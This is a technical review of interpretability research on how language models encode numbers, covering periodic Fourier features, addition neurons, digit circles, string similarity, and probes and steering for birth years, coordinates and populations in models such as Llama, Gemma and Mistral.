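The swaps show that the model computes a total, but not that the total is periodic. For that, Feucht and colleagues took the directions of their sine and cosine probes for plain addition and used them to change the model's answers about dates. For each period *T*, they moved the vector to the point

α · r · (cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T))

where *n*′ is the total they wanted, *r* is the vector's original distance from the centre of that circle, and α sets the strength. "Four months after March" has a total of 7, so a change to 6 should make the model answer June instead of July.

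On average, the answers moved to the intended month, weekday or hour. This is good evidence that the directions matter, since the probes were not trained on questions about dates. But steering required α = 10, which puts the vector ten times as far from the centre as normal. The results also varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. At its normal size, the periodic signal may be only part of what later layers respond to.

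### The 28 addition neurons

Each MLP neuron writes along a fixed direction, and its activation sets how far. The researchers measured how much of each layer-18 neuron's direction lay within the answer subspace for plain addition. They kept the 28 neurons, or 0.2 per cent of the MLP, that were above a threshold chosen by eye. Using the same threshold, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

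They then switched off either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in that MLP, and left the rest of the model intact. The date questions in this table have steps of at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 active | The 28 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |

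The neurons form clusters by period. Those in the period-5 cluster, for example, activate every five steps as the total rises and write along the directions of the period-5 circle. The clusters write in directions at right angles to one another, so each can write to its own circle without changing the others.

Within a cluster, the neurons' contributions add as vectors. For "four hours after 18:00", the summed vectors on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 point to the position of 22, while those on the circles with periods 50 and 100 are close to zero. Because 2 and 22 share a point on each of the four shorter circles, something other than these neurons must separate 22:00 from 02:00. Feucht and colleagues think their threshold missed some neurons with long periods. The errors on plain addition are consistent with this, since most of the extra mistakes with only the 28 neurons active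 came when both numbers were large.

#### Does this supply the missing multiplication?

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the stage at which GPT-J's MLPs multiply waves from the two numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. In 17 of the 28 neurons for the hours task, one reading depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the step. In one neuron, the first reading is high for hours divisible by 5, and the second is high for steps that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

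Such neurons could implement the Clock algorithm directly. Let *x* and *y* be the angles of the two inputs, and ignore the bend that the neuron's gate applies to one reading. Four neurons would then be enough for one circle:

| Neuron computes | Writes towards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| cos x · cos y | 0° | the two combine to cos(x + y) |
| sin x · sin y | 180° | |
| sin x · cos y | 90° | the two combine to sin(x + y) |
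| cos x · sin y | 90° | |

The real period-5 cluster has six neurons, and their combined arrow points only roughly in the right direction, so the match to the trigonometric identities is loose. It is even looser on plain addition, where none of the 28 neurons follows this division of roles.

The study fills much of the gap by identifying the layer and most of the important neurons in it, and by showing how their outputs combine into an angle. It doesn't settle whether the neurons compute waves or apply heuristics, since a neuron that responds to hours divisible by 5 and steps with remainder 1 fits either description. It also doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February.

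### Gemma 4 and the causal role of Fourier features

All of this evidence comes from one model. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (October 2026) compared it with Google's Gemma 4 12B in *Beyond the Readout*. Gemma accepts images as well as text and writes numbers one digit at a time. They used sums and differences with results from 0 to 99, and turned off the model's option to reason in text before answering.

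Gemma has periodic structure. From about layer 35 of 48, the vectors begin to form a circle ordered by the last digit of the result, and the circle is clear by layer 38. To test whether the model uses this structure, Juan and colleagues first learned a causal subspace of 22 directions at layer 43. Swapping coordinates in this subspace between two prompts made the model write the other prompt's full answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the task. They then ranked the directions by alignment with the Fourier features and swapped only some of them.

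| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect from the 11 most Fourier-aligned directions | 84% | 23% |
| Share from the remaining directions alone | little | 7% |
| Average squared cosine between those 11 and the Fourier features | 13.1% | 2.6% |
| Steering along Fourier features gives the intended number | 52% | about 5% |

The gap is large, but the first row exaggerates it somewhat. Llama's subspace had only 16 directions, so the top 11 made up more than two thirds of it, compared with half in Gemma. The test also counts an intervention as a success only if the model writes the whole number correctly, so a swap that transfers half the information may score almost zero. In Gemma, the two halves of the subspace recover 23 and 7 per cent separately but produce the full effect together.

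The third row shows that even in Llama, the directions most aligned with Fourier features consist mostly of something else. Their average squared cosine is 13.1 per cent, which is still far above the roughly 0.4 per cent expected from random directions. The 84 per cent therefore doesn't measure what pure Fourier features can do. Steering tests these features more directly, and it shows an equally clear difference between the models.

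### The same number in text and in pictures

Gemma can read "17 + 35" as text or from a picture of the expression. Juan and colleagues learned a separate causal subspace for addition and subtraction in each format, then tested whether a subspace from one format worked in the other. They scored the result as

recovery = (borrowed − random) / (own − random)

where each term is the success rate of swaps in a subspace: one borrowed from the other format, the format's own, or a random one of the same size.

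A subspace taken from a different format but the same operation recovered 53.2 per cent of the effect on average. Recovery was higher, at 77.3 per cent, when the format stayed the same and the operation switched between addition and subtraction. The directions therefore change more with the format than with the operation.

The researchers next looked at how the vector changes when one number is replaced with another, such as 52 with 71. They searched for one rotation and one scaling factor that would turn these changes in text into the matching changes in pictures. The methods compare as follows on expressions left out of the fit.

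| Method | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Borrowed subspace, no adjustment | 53.2% |
| Scaling without the fitted rotation | 0.6% |
| Rotation only | 71.8% |
| Rotation and scaling | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 96.3% |

A rotation preserves the angles between vectors and their relative lengths, so the numbers must have nearly the same arrangement in both formats, but in different orientations. The arrangement is also smaller for pictures, since the fit from text to pictures shrinks the changes to about 65 per cent of their length. A probe fitted on text could miss much of the same information in a picture unless someone first aligned the two.

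### Directions the output layer cannot read

Similar arrangements might arise only because every task ends with a choice among the same ten digit tokens. Juan and colleagues tested this by splitting each 22-dimensional subspace into two parts. The first part has nine directions, which contain everything in the subspace that can make one digit more likely than another as the next token. The second has the other 13, which the output layer can't use.

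The 13 hidden directions still encode the number. After alignment between tasks, they were enough to identify a number left out of the alignment from 20 candidates 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 38.3 per cent for random subspaces of the same size that were also invisible to the output layer. The directions must encode more than the last digit, which alone would give only about 45 per cent accuracy because several of the 20 candidates usually share it.

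But swapping them alone produced the other number in only 3 to 6 per cent of cases. This is because Gemma writes 52 as two tokens, so before the first token it has to output only the 5.

To show this, the researchers built vectors from two numbers with the same first digit. For example, they combined the nine readable directions from a prompt whose answer was 52 with the 13 hidden ones from a prompt whose answer was 57. The probability of the first digit barely changed, but the model wrote 57 in 69.2 per cent of cases and 52 in 3.7 per cent. When they supplied the first digit themselves, the hidden directions determined the model's top choice for the second digit in 77.6 per cent of cases. Hidden directions from an unrelated number with the same first digit did not have this effect. The information reaches the next position through attention, and within a few layers it moves into directions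 that the output layer can read.

These directions seem to hold a number that the model is about to write, whether or not it had to calculate it. When Gemma only had to repeat a number such as 43, the vector showed much of the same arrangement.

Juan and colleagues repeated the main steps on Ministral 3 14B, another model that handles images and writes one digit per token. Its causal subspaces controlled the full answer in 30 to 40 per cent of cases, less often than in the first model. The hidden directions still changed the second digit, making the substituted digit the top choice in 38.9 per cent of cases, up from 5.3 per cent.

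### Why might Gemma differ from Llama?

Researchers have tested the choice of layer more directly than any other explanation. Layer 43 is close to Gemma's output, and the model might use a periodic code in earlier layers. But when Juan and colleagues steered at several other layers where the result forms, and at several token positions, success stayed near 5 per cent. The strength of the steering could still matter, given the tenfold enlargement that Llama needed.

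Digit-level tokens are a plausible cause, but the evidence is indirect. Gemma generates each digit separately, and the directions that determine a single digit need not be periodic. When the researchers removed the digit-readout directions from Gemma's causal subspace, the subspace's control over the answer fell below 1 per cent. Swapping Fourier-aligned directions would fail for the same reason if the swap missed some of the digit-readout directions.

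Single-digit tokens don't prevent circular encodings. Levy and Geva found circles for separate digits in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit. Fu and colleagues found that splitting numbers across tokens encouraged periodic structure in models trained only on addition. Their models learned separable remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 when numbers of up to nine digits were split into several three-digit tokens, but probes stayed near chance when every number and sum fitted into one token. The researchers did not compare one-digit with three-digit tokens, or test whether the models used the remainders.

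No controlled experiment has tested whether multimodal training explains why Fourier features had little effect in Gemma. Images in the prompt can't be the whole cause, because the effect was also small in text arithmetic, but training on images could still have changed how the model handles text. Fu and colleagues found the usual spikes in the embeddings of Llama 4, which is also multimodal. Gemma has visible periodic structure too, so the spikes don't show that Llama 4 uses these features. The two models also differ in size, training data and later tuning, and any of these differences might matter.

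The evidence that models compute with periodic features is therefore strong for Llama 3.1 8B and weak for Gemma. The helix experiments in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B also support it. Štefánik and colleagues compared only the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families when they described sinusoidal number representations as almost universal. Kadlčík and colleagues had found an exception in those families, in the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B.

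Ministral can't separate the remaining explanations, single-digit tokens and multimodal training, because it shares both with Gemma. Juan and colleagues also did not run the Fourier test on it. Mistral 7B would be more informative, since it has single-digit tokens but was not trained on images. Llama 4 has the opposite combination, since it was trained on images but uses single tokens for longer numbers.

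## Do models store a number digit by digit?

Levy and Geva argue that a language model stores 347 as three separate digits, each on its own circle, rather than as a single quantity. They suspected this because models' wrong answers often have only one wrong digit. Much of the evidence fits both their account and the seemingly competing one based on Fourier features, because a wave with period 100 is very hard to tell apart from a tens digit.

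### Reading each digit from its own circle

Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit position. In base *b*, the probe's target for a digit *d* is a point on a circle:

circle(d) = [cos(2πd/b), sin(2πd/b)]

In base 10, a 3 belongs at 108° and a 7 at 252°. The probe learns two directions, the rows of a matrix *P*, and the vector's coordinates along them give a point. Its angle gives the digit:

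digit = (b/2π) × angle of P·h, to the nearest whole number

The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time, and took the vector at the last token. They tested the probes on 200 numbers that were not used to fit them, and counted a prediction as correct only if every digit was right. The averages below start at layer 3 because earlier layers have not yet combined the tokens of longer numbers.

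| Base | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 13% | 24% | 28% |
| 5 | 67% | 72% | 84% | 98% |
| 9 | 7% | 8% | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 91% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% | 12% | 29% |
| 2,000 | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | 3% |

Apart from 5 and 10, no base averaged more than 16 per cent. The scoring penalises small bases, because a number below 2,000 can have 11 binary digits and one wrong digit makes the whole number count as wrong. But base 14 needs at most three digits and still averaged only about 6 per cent, so the number of digits alone doesn't explain the advantage of base 10.

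The base-2,000 row puts the whole value on one circle. Neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart, so an error of a tenth of a degree gives the wrong number. The low score shows that no single circle is that precise, but the value may still be available in another form, such as the many waves that Kadlčík and colleagues combined.

The base-10 scores are also weaker evidence for circles than they look. If a model gave each of the ten digits its own unrelated direction, a linear probe could still map those directions to ten points on a circle, in any order. High accuracy therefore shows that each digit is linearly readable, but not that the digits form a circle. Repeating the fit with the digits in a scrambled order around the circle would help, because that fit should fail if the digits lie on a circle in a plane.

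Some of this evidence comes from PCA, which does not use the digit labels. Levy and Geva averaged Llama's vectors over all numbers with the same tens digit, and the ten averages formed a ring in the first two principal components. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) saw a similar ring for the hundreds digit of a sum in Gemma 2 2B, just before the model wrote that digit. Their circular probe read the digit with about 92 per cent accuracy in the last layers, matching a small neural network. A probe that placed the digits along a line failed.

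Levy and Geva also tested the Llama probes, which they had fitted only on numerals, on the words "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy peaked at 68.6 per cent in layer 14. This suggests that the model converts words and numerals into partly the same form, though the test covered only 51 words and accuracy was lower in other layers.

### What base 5 reveals

Base 5 did much better than separate decimal digits would allow. The second digit from the right in base 5 depends on the last two decimal digits. For example, 32 is 112 in base 5 and 37 is 122. The second digit is 1 for 30 to 34, 2 for 35 to 39, 3 for 40 to 44, and 4 for 45 to 49.

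Each of these changes is a 72° turn on the base-5 circle, but the starting point differs for each tens digit, so the direction of the shift does too. If the vector were just a sum of one part for each decimal digit, the last digit would always add the same shift. The best-fitting linear probe would then point halfway between the two candidates and get about half of them right.

Both models averaged well above 50 per cent accuracy for whole numbers, and Mistral reached 98 per cent in its best layer. Their vectors must therefore contain something that depends on combinations of decimal digits. A wave with period 25 would be enough, since its angle fixes the last two base-5 digits. Periods of 5, 25 and 125 all divide 1,000, so they fit three-digit decimal notation, but higher binary digits require periods such as 16 and 32, which don't. This is an inference from the published accuracies, and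 Levy and Geva do not test it.

### Adding five to one digit

To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers with the number itself. At layer 3, they reversed the sign of the vector's components along the two directions of one digit's probe. This moves the point to the opposite side of the circle, which should add 5 to the digit, wrapping around after 9, so changing the tens digit of 375 this way should give 325.

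The experiment covered this edit at each digit position for every number from 0 to 999. A result counted as exact if the chosen digit changed by 5 and the others stayed the same, and as close if it missed by about one step of the edited digit.

| Edited digit | Exact | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

A random replacement number would give the exact result 0.1 per cent of the time, so rates of 10 to 15 per cent are good evidence that later layers use these directions. The looser score is weaker evidence for the hundreds digit, because a random number could land within 100 of the target up to a fifth of the time. For the units digit, a random number is very unlikely to land within one of the target.

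The rates don't show that the circles are the model's main way of storing the number. At least 85 per cent of the edits missed the exact target, even though Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed components by 19, the largest factor they found at which the model still answered with a number. The edit would not change any copy of the number that is elsewhere in the vector or has already moved to another token by layer 3. The prompts also require only copying, so the result is little evidence of whether the model adds with these circles.

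Editing along a line to reach the same target number succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The comparison favours circles partly because an edit along a line has to hit one value among a thousand, while an edit on a digit circle has to hit one of only ten positions.

### Could a period-100 wave pass for a tens digit?

These angles are calculated, not measured in a model. A period-100 wave puts 37 at 133.2°, which is 25.2° further round than its position on the tens-digit circle, 108°. For any number, this gap is 3.6° times the units digit, so it ranges from 0° to 32.4° and is always less than the 36° between neighbouring tens digits.

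Next, we turn the whole wave back by 16.2°, half of the largest gap. A fitted probe would make this adjustment automatically, because it is fitted to minimise the average error.

| Number | Tens-digit circle | Period-100 wave | Wave after the shift | Nearest tens digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 108° | 108° | 91.8° | 3 |
| 37 | 108° | 133.2° | 117° | 3 |
| 39 | 108° | 140.4° | 124.2° | 3 |
| 40 | 144° | 144° | 127.8° | 4 |

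Every number is now within 16.2° of the correct angle for its tens digit, and a probe misreads the digit only if the angle is off by more than 18°. Without noise, a probe could therefore read the tens digit perfectly from a model that has only a smooth wave. A probe could also read the hundreds digit from a period-1,000 wave, but the margin shrinks from 1.8° to 0.18°, so even slight noise would cause errors near the round hundreds.

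A Fourier transform shows how similar the two encodings are. On the numbers 0 to 99, a perfect tens-digit circle has 96.8 per cent of its power at period 100. The rest, which turns the smooth wave into steps, lies at shorter periods, mainly 11.1 (1.2 per cent) and 9.1 (0.8 per cent). A probe built from enough waves can therefore describe digit circles. Štefánik and colleagues call sinusoidal encoding "decisively dominant" because their sinusoidal probes were the most accurate, but that accuracy doesn't rule out the possibility that models store each digit separately.

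Waves can also be a practical way to supply digits. The number encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) gives a language model one circle for each power of ten from a thousandth to a trillion, which makes the number's decimal scale explicit. A network could read the units digit from the period-10 circle, then subtract 3.6° per unit from the angle on the period-100 circle. This would restore the full 18° margin for the tens digit.

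#### Tests that would separate them

Levy and Geva's edit can't distinguish a tens-digit circle from a period-100 wave, because half a turn on either changes 75 to 25. On the wave, half a turn adds 50, and 125 wraps around to 25. Their ring of averages can't distinguish the two encodings either, since averaging a smooth period-100 wave over all units digits also produces ten evenly spaced points.

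One useful test is to plot the angle from the tens-digit probe against the units digit. If the model stores the tens digit, the angle should stay level from 30 to 39 and then jump at 40. If the model uses a wave, the angle should rise steadily by 3.6° at each step, and the probe's errors should cluster at numbers ending in 0 or 9.

Copying the coordinates along the two directions that encode the tens digit from 39 into 71 would test what the model uses. If those directions store a digit, the model should then treat the number as 31. If they carry a period-100 wave, it should treat the number as 41, the closest number to 39 that ends in 1, because the other directions still encode a last digit of 1.

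### Separate neurons for separate digits

*Modular Arithmetic* made a similar swap, but on the neurons that produce an answer. It tested Llama 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which write a three-digit answer as one token, on sums without carries, such as 347 + 231 = 578. For each digit position, the researchers selected the MLP neurons whose activations best distinguished the digit pairs being added, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then replaced the activations of one position's neurons with those from another sum. With the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773, the model should answer 573.

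| Model | Units changed alone | Tens changed alone | Hundreds changed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These are the shares of additions in which the model's top answer changed exactly as intended. They are well above the rates for Levy and Geva's edits, and they show that the models can change one digit of a sum without changing the others. However, about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the groups, and the researchers picked the selection threshold that worked best for each group.

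Many of the highest-scoring neurons resembled the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described. One in the units group responded to even results, and one in the hundreds group responded to results from 900 to 999. A neuron like the one in the hundreds group could belong to a digit code, a range rule or a long-period wave.

The study doesn't settle whether models store numbers as digits or waves, because it tracked only the eight answers that combine digits of the two original sums. When the researchers swapped the tens neurons in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 57 percentage points of probability and the other seven together gained 31. The remaining 26 points went to numbers outside the eight. Any answers with a tens digit off by one, which a period-100 wave would often produce, would fall in that group.

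### Numbers as strings

Digits can also matter to a model as plain symbols. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances. The numerical one depends on the ratio of the numbers:

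distance = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

The numerical distance between two positive numbers is one minus the smaller divided by the larger, with a tiny constant added so that it also works for 0. The Levenshtein distance is the fewest character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. The two can disagree sharply. The numerical distance between 99 and 100 is only 0.01, but they are three edits apart, while 100 and 200 have a numerical distance of 0.5 and are one edit apart.

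The models' ratings reflected both distances. The researchers repeated the question with the numbers written as int(100) or str(100), notation that programmers use for integers and strings. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each distance explained, averaged over the models.

| Prompt | Numerical distance alone | String distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 61% | 21% | 73% |
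| int( ) | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| str( ) | 41% | 31% | 62% |

The two distances overlap, since numbers such as 341 and 342 are close on both. String distance adds about 12 points to what numerical distance explains when the numbers appear plain, 8 when they are wrapped in int( ) and 21 when they are wrapped in str( ). Its influence therefore depends on context, but labelling the numbers as integers doesn't remove it.

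The results varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, numerical distance explained about 78 per cent of the variation and string distance 11 per cent, while for GPT-4o they explained 43 and 36 per cent. When the researchers wrote the numbers in base 4, string distance explained more than numerical distance in both models. Perhaps the models rely more on comparing symbols when the value is harder to work out.

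Ratings are only outputs, so Marjieh and colleagues also fitted linear probes to layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe for numerical distance had a correlation of 0.92 with the true distance, and one for string distance reached 0.65. Both kinds of information were therefore present when the model produced its rating, though the probes don't show that it used them. The number of digits also complicates tests for logarithmic spacing. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) attributes 8 to 15 per cent of the variation in distances between number vectors to digit count, and 55 to 63 per cent to logarithmic size.

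Similarity between digit strings can lead models to choose the wrong number. Marjieh and colleagues asked models to choose between test tubes at 685 and 791 parts per million when the target was 785. On problems like this, Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the more similar digits (here 685) over the one closer in value 37 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

None of this directly supports digit circles. String distance is the same whether a 3 is replaced with a 4 or an 8, but on a digit circle 4 is next to 3 and 8 is opposite it. Comparing the ratings with distances on digit circles would show whether the models treat digits as quantities or only as symbols.

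### Do digit tokens cause digit structure?

A model can represent a number's digits without receiving each digit as a separate token. Llama 3 8B has a single token for 347, while Mistral 7B receives it as the tokens 3, 4 and 7, yet Levy and Geva's probes did almost as well on Llama as on Mistral. The small difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of tokenization, because the models also differ in training data and many other ways.

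Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition. They varied the input and output tokens separately, so a model might read 347 as one token but write 578 as three. The models wrote the units digit first, so that no digit depended on one not yet written. At the equals sign, the researchers tried to read all three digits of the answer.

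When models wrote the answer as separate digits, only the first digit was readable, and accuracy for the other two stayed near chance in every layer. All three were readable by the last layer in models that wrote the answer as one token, although the units digit was harder to read linearly when the inputs were also single tokens. Digit tokens thus seem to reduce how much of an answer a model works out at once. Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, fits this pattern. *Modular Arithmetic* found that it has a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a short-lived one for the tens and none for the units.

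Larger models can encode digits further ahead, though, as Juan and colleagues found with the second digit in Gemma 4 12B. Baeumel and colleagues' small models also encoded some information about later digits when they generated the leading digit first, since the leading digit can depend on a carry.

It is also unclear why digits can be read from the small models that took in and produced each number as a single token. The token for 347 was an arbitrary label that didn't show its digits, and addition itself doesn't favour base 10. The result may be partly an effect of the probe. Many different sums share an answer, so the probe can learn which answers contain a 7. When Fu and colleagues tested held-out numbers in their single-token setting, the last digit could not be read. It is therefore doubtful that training on sums of such tokens explains the digits in Llama, which was also trained on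 ordinary text containing numbers, including many too long to fit into one token.

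## How do models encode years, ages and sizes?

A language model can say that Albert Einstein was born in 1879 even if the question contains no numbers. It has to retrieve the year from what it learned about the name, just as it does for a town's elevation, a country's population or which of two people is older. This is different from encoding the numeral 1879 when its digits are already in the prompt.

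In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) fitted linear probes to the 2- to 10-digit numbers in addition problems. The probes' predictions correlated closely with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1 per cent of them. When the researchers pushed a model's vectors along the direction their probe had found for the answer, the model wrote a larger answer in up to 73 per cent of cases.

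They also found a readable value that the model did not use. At the "3" in 1234, a probe can read the number so far, 123. But replacing the vector there with one from 9999 made the model add as if the number were 1294, so the model used only the single digit at that position. Quantities that researchers read from names may likewise go unused by the model.

### Probes for place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures and creative works, and news headlines. They fitted linear probes to the vector at the last token of each name. For comparison, they fitted a small neural network, which can extract information that a linear probe can't. The table shows R² on held-out names for the 70-billion-parameter model.

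| Quantity | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The neural network did little or no better, so most of the readable information is available along straight directions.

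Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could get such scores even from a model that doesn't encode coordinates. Suppose the model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan" and so on. A probe could multiply each of these by the country's latitude and add up the results. The latitudes would then come from the probe, and the model would encode only which country each place is in. A probe for dates could do the same with centuries.

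Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model itself has coordinates by leaving one whole country or century at a time out of the probe's training data. For each name, they measured error as the share of names whose predicted positions were closer to the right answer than its own prediction, so guessing scores 0.5. For places, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no other place in the country. For historical figures, it barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.119. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model has coordinates. The century test may also have been easier, because the probe had still seen people from neighboring centuries.

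They also found a neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of creative works. Holding the neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted after a prompt ending "was written in 19". This shows that a single neuron can influence the date a model predicts, though they give only one song, one film and one book as examples.

### Does the probe read a date or an era?

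Texts about people from the same period tend to use similar words. A probe might therefore use the words that surround a person's name to predict when that person died, even if the model has nothing like a timeline.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, such as GloVe's, which stay the same whatever the context. The average of the vectors for the words in a name predicted the year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57 on Gurnee and Tegmark's historical figures, compared with 0.78 for Llama 2 7B. Part of the gap arises because averaged word vectors don't identify which person a name refers to. With one static vector for each person's Wikipedia article, R² rose to 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama on the same people. This comparison somewhat favours the static vectors, because each one is already matched to the right person and they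 were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

The high R² is also weaker evidence of precision than it seems, because the deaths are spread over nearly 2,800 years. A prediction based only on the correct century has an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Llama's median error was 95 years, and among people who died in the same century, the correlation between its predictions and the true dates was only 0.12.

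A probe fitted to 2,800 years might get the order within a century wrong even if the vectors contain it, so Barenholtz removed everything from the vectors that could linearly predict the century and fitted a new probe to the rest. The correlation within centuries was still only 0.13. The same procedure for places, with countries instead of centuries, raised the correlation for latitude within a country from 0.35 to 0.55. The vectors therefore contain some detail about where a place is within its country, but little about when within a century a person lived.

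Llama may still be able to date Einstein's death more precisely than to the century. Many of the 37,539 historical figures are obscure, and the model received each name without a question. It may retrieve an exact year only when prompted for it.

Fame is another possible confound, especially for population. People write more about large cities than small ones, so a population probe could partly be measuring how often a name appears. Gurnee and Tegmark removed places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, but the remaining places still differ greatly in fame. A stricter test would compare places that are equally well known but differ in population.

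### Steering a birth year

Word associations can explain why a probe succeeds, but not what happens when researchers change the vector. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions that predict a property and then moved the vectors along them. For birth years, the method works as follows:

1. Ask the model for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people and record its answers, right or wrong.
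2. Collect the vector at the last token of each name, about 30 per cent of the way through the layers.
3. Find the directions that best predict the answers.
4. Move the vectors of other people along one of these directions and ask for their birth years.

For the third step they used partial least squares, because PCA takes no account of the answers. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the first several principal components mostly separated different types of entity. Partial least squares picks the direction *w*, of length one, that maximises

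covariance of (Xw) and y

where each row of *X* is one person's vector and *y* lists the model's answers. It then removes what this direction accounts for and looks for the next.

In Llama 2 13B, whose vectors have 5,120 coordinates, seven directions were enough to predict birth years with an R² of 0.91. The R² was at least 0.79 for death year, population, latitude and longitude, but only 0.43 for elevation. The method found no useful directions when the researchers shuffled the answers among the names.

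The researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of one direction to the vector. They scaled the strength so that 1 and −1 are the ends of the range they tested. The table shows some of the model's answers for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, and the German town of Zittau.

| Strength of the edit | Popper's birth year, direction 1 | Popper's birth year, direction 5 | Population of Zittau |
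|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

Direction 1 predicts birth years best, but edits along direction 5 change the model's answer for Popper's birth year more steadily. Some intermediate edits along direction 1 gave 1619, which is earlier than the answer at the end of the edit range.

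Heinzerling and Inui measured steadiness with the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the edits with the order of the answers. It is close to 1 if stronger edits nearly always give larger answers, however unevenly the answers grow. These are the averages for 100 new entities per property in Llama 2 13B:

| Property | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Start of a person's working life | 0.90 |
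| Elevation | 0.88 |
| Birth year | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.55 |

Longitude is a hard case, because it jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific.

#### Monotone is not the same as linear

A representation is monotone if moving in one direction always increases the quantity. It is also linear if equal steps add equal amounts. The representation of Zittau's population is monotone but far from linear. The Spearman correlation is 0.98, yet the first small step changes the model's answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and the answer later stays at 7.5 billion for half of the upward range. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model may be more likely to output numbers that are common in text, such as the populations of China and the world.

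Their formal definition uses "linear" in a different sense. The difference between any two entities' vectors must be a positive or negative multiple of one direction *u*. "Monotone" means that these multiples must also follow the order of the quantities. The vectors for real people can't meet this definition exactly, because two people differ in much more than their birth years. The experiments therefore test the looser claim that moving along *u* changes the answer steadily.

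The edits covered five layers and up to four tokens, including one after the name, so some of their effect could come from changing the number the model is about to write rather than what it has retrieved about Popper. This might help explain why elevation is easy to steer even though the directions predict it poorly.

### Using years to compare people

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether models also use these directions to compare ages, with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" In Llama 3 8B, five directions from partial least squares predicted birth year, death year and latitude with an R² above 0.8. The researchers then moved the second name's vector along the first direction. For birth and death years, this changed the model's yes-or-no answer clearly more often than moving it in a random direction, but only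 in the first half of the layers. They found similar effects for birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

For latitude, the edit did little better than a random one. Llama also answered at most 56 per cent of these questions correctly, so it may not have been comparing latitudes. The results for birth years are stronger, but the researchers counted every changed answer as a success. A better test would check whether moving Messi's birth year later produces "yes" and moving it earlier produces "no".

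An earlier study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), traced a simpler comparison between written years in the smallest GPT-2 model. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with two digits above 32. On average, it gave valid years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

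The researchers found that a few attention heads copy the starting year to the last token. The MLPs in the last three of the model's 12 layers then raise the logits of later years. Each neuron raises the logits of some years and lowers those of others. No single neuron makes the comparison, but the ten most important neurons in one MLP together roughly produce the right pattern. This is much like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues later described for arithmetic.

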